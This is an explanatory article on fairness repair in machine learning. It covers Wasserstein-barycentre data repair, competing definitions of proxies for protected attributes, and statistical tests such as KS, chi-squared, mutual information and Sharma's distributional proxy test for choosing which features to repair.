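# Choosing which features to repair for fairness: proxies for protected attributes and the role of domain experts

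## Background: repairing data and why features must be chosen

Data repair is a method in algorithmic fairness, the study of how computer models come to treat groups of people differently and how to prevent it. It involves changing values in a data set before training a model on it, so that the values have the same or nearly the same distribution in each group. For example, a bank could repair the incomes in its loan records so that women's and men's incomes have the same distribution, and then train a credit model on the altered records. The bank first has to decide which columns to repair.

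Researchers write S for the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which decisions should not depend. X stands for the features, the other recorded variables that a model may use, such as income, education and hours worked. Y is the outcome to predict, for example whether a borrower repays, and Ŷ is the model's prediction of it. In the simplest case, S has two values, 0 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for the advantaged one, and Y = 1 is the favourable outcome.

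### The disparate impact ratio

The disparate impact ratio is the favourable-outcome rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group:

DI = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

If a lender approves 30% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, which is called statistical parity. With Y in place of Ŷ, the same formula measures the difference already in the historical records. The ratio does not measure accuracy. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of deciding by coin toss, which is perfectly fair in this sense but has no practical use.

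Many authors compare the ratio with 0.8. A California commission introduced this threshold for employment practice in 1971, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) later advocated it. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) used it to define disparate impact in data sets and algorithms. They cautioned that a ratio below 0.8 is not in itself illegal, because an employer can plead business necessity. The EEOC now plans to withdraw its disparate impact guidelines, and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule. Researchers can use 0.8 as a benchmark with or without the guidelines.

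### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

An obvious remedy is to delete the column S, so that no model can use it. Besse and colleagues tried this on the Adult Income data, which describe about 48,000 people from a 1994 US census database. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the records themselves, roughly 11% of women and 30% of men earn more than that, and the ratio for gender is 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.38).

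Besse and colleagues trained logistic regression, decision tree and gradient boosting models with and without the gender column. The disparate impact ratio and the accuracy barely changed. Their explanation is that other columns correlate with gender so strongly that a model can reconstruct it from them. Researchers call a feature that carries such information a proxy, though they disagree about the exact definition.

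Two other simple remedies did no better. The first cut the number of men in the data from 32,650 to 16,192, to match the number of women, and gave much the same ratios. The second computed each person's prediction twice, once with their true gender and once with the opposite one, and kept the more favourable result. Changing someone's recorded gender therefore could not change their outcome, yet the gap between women and men stayed almost the same.

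### Changing the data, the algorithm or the outputs

Developers can try to reduce the gap after, during or before training. Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a finished model. For example, Besse and colleagues lowered the approval threshold for women until the ratio came close to 0.8, but this also clearly increased the number of women whom the model wrongly classed as high earners. In-processing changes the training algorithm. *FairPOT* (2025) describes one version, which adds a penalty that grows as the groups' score distributions move apart.

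Pre-processing methods change the data and leave the algorithm alone. Repair is one of them, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) places it beside others that give some records more weight than the rest. Their practical advantage is that they don't require access to the model. In *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025) assume, as the realistic case, that the algorithm is unknown and that the people concerned about fairness cannot modify it. Feldman and colleagues add that a developer can train any strong classifier on the repaired data.

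### Repairing one numeric feature

Feldman and colleagues introduced the basic procedure, which ranks people within their own group on a feature such as income, then gives everyone at the same rank a common value. For example, if the incomes in thousands are 20, 30 and 40 in group S = 0 and 30, 40 and 50 in group S = 1, the two people at each rank both receive the midpoint of their original incomes.

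| Rank within the group | Income, S = 0 | Income, S = 1 | Repaired income, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Middle | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Highest | 40 | 50 | 45 |

Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income of 35 or more. It approves one in three people from the first group and two in three from the second using the original incomes, a ratio of 0.5. It approves two in three from each group using the repaired incomes, a ratio of 1. Any other cut-off would also give equal rates, since the two groups' repaired incomes are identical. The repair keeps the order of people within each group, so the lender still prefers those who earned more than others in their group.

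In a real data set the groups differ in size, and percentiles take the place of ranks. Write F_s(x) for the share of group s with a value of x or less. The repaired value of a person in that group is then

x̃ = F_B⁻¹(F_s(x))

where F_B⁻¹ converts a percentile into a value of the common distribution. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores. Women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, men a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75 in both groups. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 each stand two standard deviations above their group's mean, and both receive 625.

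The repaired value depends on S as well as on x. In the income table, an income of 30 becomes 35 in one group and 25 in the other. Whoever carries out the repair must therefore know each person's group, even if the model trained afterwards never uses it. New applicants' data must be repaired too, and their incomes may fall between those in the original data. De-Diego and colleagues built their method to extend the repair smoothly to values absent from the training data, so that nobody has to recompute the whole repair for each new batch of people.

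### The general form: the Wasserstein barycentre

With several features at once there is no single ranking of people, and averaging equal ranks no longer works. Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues (2019), in *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory*, analysed a more general form of repair, in which the common distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the square root of the smallest mean squared distance over which one must move the points of the first to turn it into the second. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the feature distributions of the two groups, and π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population, the barycentre is the distribution ν that minimises

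π₀W²(μ₀, ν) + π₁W²(μ₁, ν)

Repair then moves each group onto ν with as little total movement as possible. For a single feature, this means averaging the groups' values at equal ranks, weighted by group size. If three-quarters of the population belonged to group S = 1, the common incomes in the example would be 27.5, 37.5 and 47.5.

This remains the standard formulation. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) describes repair in the same two steps, computing the barycentre and then aligning each group with it, and *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) uses it to test new algorithms. The formulas apply to whatever columns X contains, but they don't help us choose those columns.

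### The choice of features

When they turn from simulated to real data, De-Diego and colleagues write that someone must analyse the features before any repair to decide which to transform and which to leave unmodified. They propose testing for differences between the two groups with quantitative fairness metrics such as the disparate impact ratio. They also say that the choice depends strongly on the context and the data, and they suggest involving a diverse group of experts, especially people from the field of application and sociologists, who can explain the historical, cultural and systemic factors behind unfair predictions. If the model is to decide who receives a medical treatment, for example, they would consult the staff in charge of that treatment. The selected features form a set, X*, which their repair procedure takes as input.

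Repairing every feature would make the choice unnecessary and give the strongest guarantee. If all the features together have the same distribution in both groups, every model trained on them has a disparate impact ratio of 1. But repair also loses information. Suppose that, in the income example, people repay a loan exactly when their true income is 35 or more. A cut-off at 35 on the original incomes classifies all six people correctly. After repair, the person in the first group who earned 30 and will default has the same recorded income, 35, as the person in the second group who earned 40 and will repay. No rule that uses only repaired income can separate them, so at least one of the six decisions is wrong.

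A preprint of the 2019 paper, by del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), puts a ceiling on this loss. They compare the best classifier on the repaired features with the best one that has the original features and S. The extra error is at most

2√2 · K · √(π₀W²(μ₀, ν) + π₁W²(μ₁, ν))

where K is a limit on how steeply the probability of a favourable outcome changes as the features change. The square root measures how far the repair moves people on average, and the barycentre makes it as small as possible. Each additional feature that differs between the groups increases it. Since this is only an upper bound, the actual loss may be much smaller. Feldman and colleagues also question whether a fall in accuracy is always a loss: if the earlier accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions, lower accuracy may be the desired result.

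Repairing too few features leaves the group identifiable from the rest. In one simulation, De-Diego and colleagues generated five features whose means each differed by 1 between the groups, and repaired only the first. The means and variances they used imply that an ideal guesser would misidentify the group about 9% of the time with no features repaired. Fully repairing the first feature removes all the information it carries about the group, but raises that error rate only to about 11%.

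Repair can also fall short by moving a chosen feature's values only part of the way. Feldman and colleagues proposed such partial repair as a compromise between fairness and accuracy, with a parameter λ that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). At λ = 0.5, the incomes in the first group become 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, and those in the second become 27.5, 37.5 and 47.5. A cut-off at 35 still approves one person in three from the first group and two in three from the second, as before. A person's group also becomes easier to identify from income, because incomes of 30 and 40 used to occur in both groups but each of the six new values occurs in only one.

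Such tiny groups exaggerate the effect, but del Barrio and colleagues showed that it can also occur with continuous data. In one version of their example, one group's values are spread evenly between 2 and 3 and the other's between −3 and −2. After 80% of the full repair, the ranges are 0 to 1 and −1 to 0, so the sign of the value still reveals the group. They proposed random repair instead, in which each person receives the fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original. The share of people repaired then limits how far apart the two distributions can remain. At λ = 0.8, their total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, is at most 0.2.

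## What makes a feature a proxy

Whether someone repairs a feature can depend on whether it counts as a proxy, but researchers use the word in several senses. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious". Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes the claim that zip code is a proxy for race, which describes an association in the data, from the claim that a credit-scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race, which describes the model. A lender's records can show the association even if its model ignores zip codes.

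Most definitions of a proxy are based on the feature's association with S, the reason it predicts Y, its causal relation to S, or its use inside a model.

### Association

In the broadest sense, a proxy is any feature that can be used to reconstruct the protected attribute S. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) uses Tschantz's term "proxy capacity" for how well this can be done. For example, one column in the Adult Income data records each person's relationship to the householder. The value "husband" belongs to 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" to 2,328 women and three men. These two values cover about 45% of the people in the data and reveal their sex almost perfectly. Other values, such as "own child" (4,205 men and 3,376 women), reveal much less.

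The relationship column is a simple proxy, because it reveals the group by itself. Weerts and colleagues call a set of features a complex proxy if the features reveal the group only in combination. Their example is a boys' school that began admitting girls in a particular year. Attendance alone doesn't reveal a person's sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and age alone doesn't either. But anyone who attended the school and is old enough to have left before the change must be male.

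Measuring association requires only the feature and S for a sample of people, and the statistics range from correlation coefficients to models trained to predict S. The result depends on the sample. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to race in the world as a whole, closely related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and closely related in Atlanta, so whether it is a proxy depends on where the lender or employer uses it. A feature can also be more informative about S when combined with other features. For example, the language someone speaks at home is much better evidence that they are an immigrant if we also know which country they live in.

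The main objection to this definition is that it covers too much. Almost every feature has some association with race, and requiring a minimum strength of association doesn't fully solve the problem. Tschantz gives the example of a doctor who uses a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant to predict sickle cell anaemia. The variant is more common in some racial groups, so the test result is associated with race. Yet it would be odd to call the result a proxy for race, because it is directly relevant to the disease.

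*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines a proxy by logical certainty rather than strength of association. The definition starts from background knowledge, a set of rules that all real people satisfy. A feature is a proxy if, in some context described without mentioning the feature or the protected attribute S, the rules alone do not determine S, but adding the feature's value does. At least one real person must fit the description.

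One example comes from the German Credit data, in which no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. Among car borrowers in the data, being single therefore implies being male, so marital status is a proxy for gender within that group. A model that approves single car borrowers makes the same decisions about applicants in the data as one that approves single male car borrowers. The usual check, which changes a person's gender and looks for a different decision, would find bias only in the model that uses gender.

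This definition catches proxies that matter only in a small part of the data, but a single exception is enough to make it miss one. If even one woman borrowed for a car, the rule would be false and the definition would miss this proxy, even if 99% of such borrowers were men. In a small data set, the rule may also hold by chance.

### Predictiveness

A narrower definition depends on why a feature is useful. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, attribute this definition to the US Federal Reserve. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in the Federal Reserve discussion paper *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, describe the concern as a variable that is predictive because it acts as a surrogate for group membership, not because it predicts performance within any group. Under the strict form of the definition, a proxy predicts Y in the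 whole population but has no predictive value once S is held constant.

In a car insurance example, Weerts and colleagues suppose that women drive more safely than men, and that an insurer with no direct measure of careful driving uses part-time work as a predictor. In an invented group of 100 women and 100 men, 10% of the women and 20% of the men make claims, whatever hours they work.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
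|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 6 claims from 60 drivers (10%) | 4 from 20 (20%) | 10 from 80 (12.5%) |
| Full-time | 4 from 40 (10%) | 16 from 80 (20%) | 20 from 120 (16.7%) |

Part-time workers appear to be safer drivers, but only because more of them are women. Among women alone, or men alone, working hours don't predict claims. If part-time workers also made fewer claims than full-time workers of the same sex, working hours would help predict claims even when sex is known, and would be at most partly a proxy for sex.

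Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, express a similar idea in causal terms. They count a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome because S itself affects the outcome. As Weerts and colleagues explain, this excludes some features associated with S. Suppose that education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less likely to be religious. An employer's model that judges applicants by their vocabulary may then disadvantage religious people. But vocabulary predicts qualifications through education, not religion, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination.

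Applying the predictiveness definition requires Y as well as the feature and S, and the result holds only for a particular prediction task. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, considers this dependence on the task a weakness, objecting that the definition ignores the feature's overall relationship to group membership. The sickle cell test predicts anaemia within each racial group, so it is not a proxy for that task. If a lender found that the same test predicted loan defaults, the likely explanation would be its link with race, and it would then be a proxy. Both answers seem right, but the lender can't reach this one by studying the feature and S alone.

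Measuring a feature's contribution to a prediction is difficult in practice. In a linear model, an analyst can add S and see how far the feature's coefficient shifts. For complex models, Kumar and colleagues note that researchers have long disagreed about what to measure. Some measure how much the output changes when the feature changes, while others measure how much the feature improves accuracy, or its importance alongside every possible subset of the other features.

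### Causal paths

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) defines proxies with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. A proxy is a descendant of the protected attribute S (a variable that can be reached from S by following the arrows) that the modeller chooses to label as a proxy. The intended proxies are observable features, such as a name or the language spoken at home, that are clearly correlated with S and that the modeller thinks should not affect the prediction, so the definition includes a moral judgement.

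They next define what it means for a model to be free of discrimination through a proxy X. For any two values x and x′,

P(Ŷ | do(X = x)) = P(Ŷ | do(X = x′))

Here do(X = x) means setting everyone's X to x and letting the consequences follow, rather than selecting people who already have that value. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to imagine changing someone's name or language because it is hard to say what changing their race would involve.

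A model can be discriminatory even if it gives a proxy no weight, because the proxy can affect other features the model uses. Weerts and colleagues describe a model that screens applicants for a software job by their university subject and years of programming experience. Suppose the modeller labels subject as a proxy for gender, and studying computer science adds two years of experience. The model awards three points per year of experience and none for subject. Setting everyone's subject to computer science, rather than to a subject without programming, would raise their scores by six points, so the model counts as discriminatory. Deleting the subject column wouldn't change the scores. To remove the effect, the modeller would have to keep the column and deduct six points from computer science graduates. Gender could still affect the score by any route that doesn't pass through subject.

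Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a stricter approach, which treats every path from S as objectionable unless it passes through a resolving variable, meaning a feature that the modeller has accepted. A feature that nobody has judged is suspect under this approach because it counts as a non-resolving variable, but it is acceptable if the modeller lists proxies instead.

The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that the causal definition works only if the causal graph is valid, and two experts may draw different graphs from the same data. The definition also excludes features that share a cause with the attribute but don't result from it. Tschantz gives the example of an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so looks for people willing to collect shopping carts. Most people would call that willingness a proxy for low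 healthcare costs, but the definition excludes it because good health causes both.

### Use inside a model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) looks for proxies inside the trained model. It breaks the model into intermediate computations, such as one branching condition in a decision tree. A model has proxy use if one of these computations is both strongly associated with the protected attribute S and influences the output.

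They explain this with a bank that decides on home loans by postcode. Suppose that there are four postcodes of equal size, that everyone in W1 and W2 is white and everyone in B1 and B2 is black, and that half of each group is keen to borrow. Three possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Disparate impact ratio | Component | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept W1 and W2 | 0 | Lives in W1 or W2 | 1 | 0.5 |
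| Accept W1 and B1 | 1 | Lives in W1 or B1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Accept keen applicants from W1 and W2, and reluctant ones from B1 and B2 | 1 | Lives in W1 or W2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rule that accepts W1 and B1 is harmless in this respect, although postcode reveals race perfectly. The rule that considers keenness has the same disparate impact ratio, but it offers loans to the black applicants who are least likely to take them. Comparing approval rates by race cannot distinguish the two rules, but inspecting the model can, because only one rule contains a component that separates black from white applicants.

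Influence in the table is the probability that the decision changes when one person's value for the component is replaced with that of another person drawn at random. The association between a component C and S is

1 − [H(C | S) + H(S | C)] / H(C, S)

where H measures uncertainty: H(C | S) is what remains uncertain about C once S is known, and H(C, S) is the total uncertainty about both. The measure is 1 only if each can be predicted from the other. This two-way condition stops the whole postcode from counting as a perfect proxy. Postcode reveals race, but race only narrows the postcode down to two, so their association is 0.5. Datta and colleagues leave the user to set thresholds for both quantities, and here the association threshold would have to exceed 0.5 for the harmless rule to pass.

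Their method requires the model's code and a data set that records S, but no causal graph. People must also decide which instances of proxy use are acceptable, since a business may have a good reason for some of them. Tschantz gives a clear example, in which a gym uses members' locker rooms to predict which exit they will want to be picked up from. If the locker rooms are separated by sex, the model has a component that is perfectly associated with sex and influences the output, but the gym includes it because of where the locker rooms are.

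### Association, cause and intention

Tschantz treats these definitions as different combinations of a few relationships, such as the feature's association with S and its causal effect on the prediction. He also considers how these relationships are connected, for example whether the model uses the feature because it is associated with S. The insurer's use of part-time work meets that condition, but the gym's model does not.

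Some authors also consider intention. A bank that avoids certain neighbourhoods to avoid black customers is using a proxy deliberately. But Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination need not be intentional when group membership helps to predict something the firm legitimately wants to know. The firm may notice only that a neutral practice works well. Tschantz concludes that intention makes proxy discrimination worse but isn't necessary for it. Intention is of little help in choosing features to repair, because a data set doesn't record why a future model will use a column.

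He finds no single correct definition of a proxy. In his view, the term fits better as more of the relationships hold and as they grow stronger, and an outright ban on proxies must either define them artificially narrowly or rule out almost all classification. This is a stronger objection to a ban than to repair, because someone preparing data can adopt a definition for a particular purpose without claiming that it captures everything people mean by the word.

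### Two features under four definitions

Postcode and length of credit history are standard examples in lending of proxies for race and age, respectively, but they are judged differently.

| Definition | What one must know | Postcode for race | Length of credit history for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature and S | Proxy where neighbourhoods are segregated | Proxy |
| Predictiveness | The feature, S and Y | Proxy only if it fails to predict repayment among people of the same race | Probably a partial proxy |
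| Causal | A causal graph and a judgement about its paths | Proxy if race affects where people live and the modeller objects to that path | Proxy only if the modeller objects; age clearly affects it |
| Use | The trained model and data that include S | Depends on how the model groups postcodes | Depends on whether an influential component closely tracks age |

Both features are proxies by association. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) examined 312 characteristics from credit records and found that many were highly correlated with age. Most of these measured the length of credit history, and young people haven't had time to build a long one.

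They differ on predictiveness. Postcode could predict repayment even among people of the same race, for instance if a large local employer has closed, and it would then be more than a proxy. Only repayment data can show whether it does. For age there is some evidence, since the Federal Reserve concluded that certain credit characteristics serve "in part, as limited proxies for age". Length of credit history is the most likely candidate, but "in part" means that it also predicts repayment among people of similar age. Someone who repairs only pure proxies would therefore not repair it.

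Under the causal definition, credit history length and postcode raise different disputes about whether they are proxies. Age clearly affects the length of a credit history, so the dispute is about whether lenders may reward long experience with credit. For postcode, modellers may disagree about the causal graph itself. One may draw an arrow from race to postcode to represent housing discrimination. Another may hold that family background determines both, in which case postcode is not a descendant of race and can't be a proxy, even in a highly segregated city.

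Under the use definition, whether either feature is a proxy depends on how the model uses it. For example, a model that checks only whether someone's credit history exceeds two years separates age groups much less sharply than one that checks whether it exceeds thirty.

### Why the definition comes before the test

These disagreements are a reason to choose the definition before running any tests. A lender can defend using postcode because it predicts repayment within each racial group, and a critic can object that it is strongly correlated with race. Both may be right, and more testing won't resolve the dispute because they are testing for different things. Tschantz warns that even association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and accuse almost any feature of being a proxy.

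The choice of definition also determines what data to collect and how long a judgment about a feature stays valid. An association measured in one population holds for every model the lender builds for that population, whether the model predicts defaults or responses to advertising. The lender has to repeat the predictiveness test for each outcome. A causal graph of the features can serve several tasks, but the modeller may object to a path in one decision and accept it in another. A judgment based on how the model uses a feature can change every time someone retrains the model.

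The use definition has a further drawback for repair, because developers must alter the data before the final model exists. They could train a trial model on the original data and inspect it, but this doesn't help when the algorithm is unknown, as De-Diego and colleagues assume. The association definition suits repair better because repair removes association. Developers who select features by one of the narrower definitions will leave some associated features untouched, and a model may still be able to reconstruct the group from those.

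## Testing features one at a time

De-Diego and colleagues advise testing for group differences before any repair, but they don't set a cut-off for individual features. In their German Credit experiment, they repaired only the amount of credit. US lenders routinely check features for links with race and sex, but also have no official cut-off. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of how lenders test for discrimination, one lawyer said there were "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators.

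Whoever prepares the data therefore has to choose both a statistic and a cut-off. The statistics below measure the association between one feature and the protected attribute S, but they suit different types of feature, and each can miss patterns that another would detect.

### Numeric features

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares a feature's whole distribution in the two groups. As before, F_s(x) is the share of group s with a value of x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

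D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the earlier example, one group has incomes of 20, 30 and 40 and the other has incomes of 30, 40 and 50. A third of the first group earns 20 or less and nobody in the second group does, so the gap at 20 is 1/3. The gap is no larger at any other income, so D is 1/3. Full repair reduces D to 0. *The Fair Lending Model* explains that lenders also use this statistic to measure how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. Lenders want a high value for that purpose, but when testing a feature for fairness, a high value is a concern because it means the groups' distributions differ widely.

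The KS test can miss differences at the extremes. Suppose 1% of women and no men have a value above 90, and the groups are otherwise alike. Anyone with such a value must be a woman, but the KS statistic D is only about 0.01.

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Because S has only two values, the coefficient depends on the difference between the group means, m₁ − m₀:

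r = √(π₀π₁) · (m₁ − m₀) / σ

where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' population shares and σ is the feature's standard deviation. Correlation is easy to compute and explain, but it is 0 whenever the means are equal. If one group's incomes are 20, 30 and 40 and the other's are 10, 30 and 50, the correlation is 0, yet an income of 10 or 50 reveals the second group. *FairTest* (2015), which describes a tool for finding unfair effects in software, recommends Pearson's correlation for pairs of numeric variables because it is easy to interpret, while warning that a correlation of 0 does not imply independence. Spearman's correlation uses ranks in place of values. It suits ordered categories and is less sensitive to a few huge incomes, but it is also 0 in this example.

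Distance correlation was designed to avoid this problem. It measures whether people who are far apart on the feature also tend to belong to different groups, and it is 0 only if the feature and S are independent. The simplest way to compute it compares every pair of people, or about 50 million pairs for a data set of 10,000. Its values are also harder to explain to a non-statistician than a difference in means.

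### Categorical features

For categorical features such as occupation, the chi-squared test compares the number of people in each combination of category and group with the number expected if the two were unrelated. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, apply a version of it to lending decisions. Their German Credit data can illustrate the calculation. In the data, 109 of 310 women and 191 of 690 men defaulted. The overall default rate is 30%, so the expected numbers of defaults are 93 for women and 207 for men. The statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the four combinations of sex and default, which gives 5.7. If sex and default were unrelated, a value at least this large would occur about 1.7% of the time.

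The test becomes unreliable when the expected numbers are very small, which is common for features with many categories. In the Adult data, for example, 23 people were born in Laos. If birthplace and race were unrelated, the expected number of them in the Asian-Pacific Islander category would be less than one.

Cramér's V converts the chi-squared statistic into a measure of strength from 0 to 1. When S has two values, it is

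V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the number of people. For sex and default it is √(5.7 / 1,000), or about 0.08, which is weak. Hurlin and colleagues used V to compare every feature in the data with both gender and default.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about S. It adds up the following over all combinations of a feature value x and a group s:

P(x, s) · ln[P(x, s) / (P(x)P(s))]

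Weerts and colleagues calculated this score for six categorical features in the Adult data. With sex, relationship to the householder scored 0.271, marital status 0.112, occupation 0.099, and the others 0.013 or less. With race, native country scored 0.094 and no other feature exceeded 0.017.

They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but their figure for the relationship feature matches the raw formula. Under that formula, a feature that revealed sex perfectly would score about 0.64, which is the total uncertainty about sex when two-thirds of the people are men. *FairTest* makes scores comparable by dividing by the smaller of the two variables' total uncertainties. On that scale, relationship scores about 0.43, meaning that knowing it removes about 43% of the uncertainty about a person's sex. Readers need to know which version of mutual information a cut-off refers to in order to interpret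 it.

Mutual information also averages over all categories, which can hide a strong link in one of them. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a country where same-sex couples can't marry. Almost every gay or lesbian person there is recorded as never married, but straight people may be single, married, divorced or widowed, so the overall score is modest. They recommend looking at the table of counts as well. For numeric features, an analyst usually has to divide the values into bands first, and the score depends on the bands.

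### Predicting the group

AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, counting ties as half. In the first income example, there are nine ways to pair a person from one group with a person from the other. The person from the advantaged group earns more in six of these pairs, the same in two and less in one, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

An analyst can rank people by the feature's raw value, as in this example, or train a model to predict S from the feature and rank them by its predictions. Raw values work only if the group's share rises or falls steadily with the feature. If one group has incomes of 20, 30 and 40 and the other has incomes of 10, 30 and 50, the raw AUC is 0.5, the same as for a feature unrelated to S. A trained model can learn that the lowest and highest incomes belong to the second group, and it can also handle categories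 that have no natural order. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same class of model for this check as for the decisions, so that the check can find the same kinds of relationship.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure proxy strength by the AUC of a model trained on all the features together. But to weaken the proxies in an experiment, they removed features one by one, starting with the one most similar to S by a single-feature measure such as correlation.

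### Statistical significance and size

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature and the group were in fact unrelated. It depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the difference. Suppose that half the people in a data set are women, and that 50% of women and 51% of men have a telephone number on file. Cramér's V is 0.01 and the AUC is 0.505, however many people there are. The p-value changes enormously:

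| People in the data | Chi-squared statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | less than 10⁻²² |

The KS test behaves the same way. At the usual 5% level, D has to exceed about 0.136 when there are 200 people in each group, but only 0.0027 when there are 500,000. In a large lender's records, almost every feature will show a statistically significant difference between men and women.

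A p-value can therefore help rule out chance, but it can't show that a difference is large enough to justify a repair. The staff interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* look for disparities that are both statistically and practically significant. An analyst can test for both by estimating V, D or AUC with a confidence interval and checking whether the whole interval lies above a cut-off chosen in advance.

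All 23 people in the Adult data who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian-Pacific Islander. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since only 3% of the people in the data belong to that group, although Weerts and colleagues question the pattern's statistical significance because there are so few records. A better reason for caution is that people born in Laos make up only 0.05% of the data, so repairing this value would hardly affect the overall disparate impact ratio, though it could matter a great deal to those 23 people.

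### Testing many features

The more features an analyst tests, the more likely it is that some will appear related to the protected attribute by chance. If none of the 312 credit characteristics in the Federal Reserve's study were related to sex, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 16 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 312 tests, a p-value must be below 0.00016. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it can miss real associations. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and treats the first k results as significant.

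Suppose five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, the first four count as significant. The Bonferroni limit is 0.01, so only the first does. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three do. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the features selected by Benjamini-Hochberg will be false alarms.

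The number of tests must include every group, category and subgroup examined, not just every column. Weerts and colleagues warn that this number grows exponentially when analysts also search combinations of features and subgroups. *FairTest* combines correction with cross-validation, which checks patterns found in one part of the data against another part. Neither precaution screens out trivial differences in large samples, so the difference in the telephone example with a million people would remain significant after any of these corrections.

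How strict the test should be depends partly on whether developers will repair or delete the features it selects. If a feature has the same distribution in both groups, repairing it barely changes its values, so a false alarm mainly wastes time. Deleting it would lose everything it contributes to the prediction. Developers who plan to repair can therefore tolerate more false alarms than those who plan to delete.

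### The distributional proxy test

Sharma objects that the usual statistics measure a feature's average association with group membership across the whole population, but a complex model can single out a few people by one revealing value. His distributional proxy test therefore looks for the part of a feature that reveals the most about membership.

The test considers one group at a time, such as women. The analyst divides the feature into regions. For a categorical feature, each category is a region. For a numeric feature, the regions can be bands with equal numbers of people, such as tenths. The analyst then calculates the group's share of the people in each region, and the feature counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

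max P(group | X in region R) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the strength of evidence required. B is a Bayes factor, the proportion of the group that falls in the region divided by the proportion of everyone else that does. If 40% of women and 2% of men fall in a region, B for women is 20.

The formula for T comes from Bayes' rule, which says that the odds of belonging to the group, given that a person is in the region, are B times the odds in the whole population. Setting the group's share in the region to T gives

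T / (1 − T) = B × π / (1 − π)

and solving for T gives the threshold. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, with B = 19, the calculation is

T = (19 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 19 × 0.2) = 3.8 / 4.6 = 0.826

A simpler rule would use the same threshold for every group, for instance a share of 95%. The odds at 95% are 19 to 1. For a group that makes up half the population, reaching them requires B = 19. A group with a 3% share starts from odds of only 0.03 to 0.97, so the same rule requires B of about 614. Sharma instead fixes B and lets the threshold vary:

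| Group's share of the population | B required by a fixed threshold of 0.95 | Threshold T when B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 76 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 19 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 4.75 | 0.99 |

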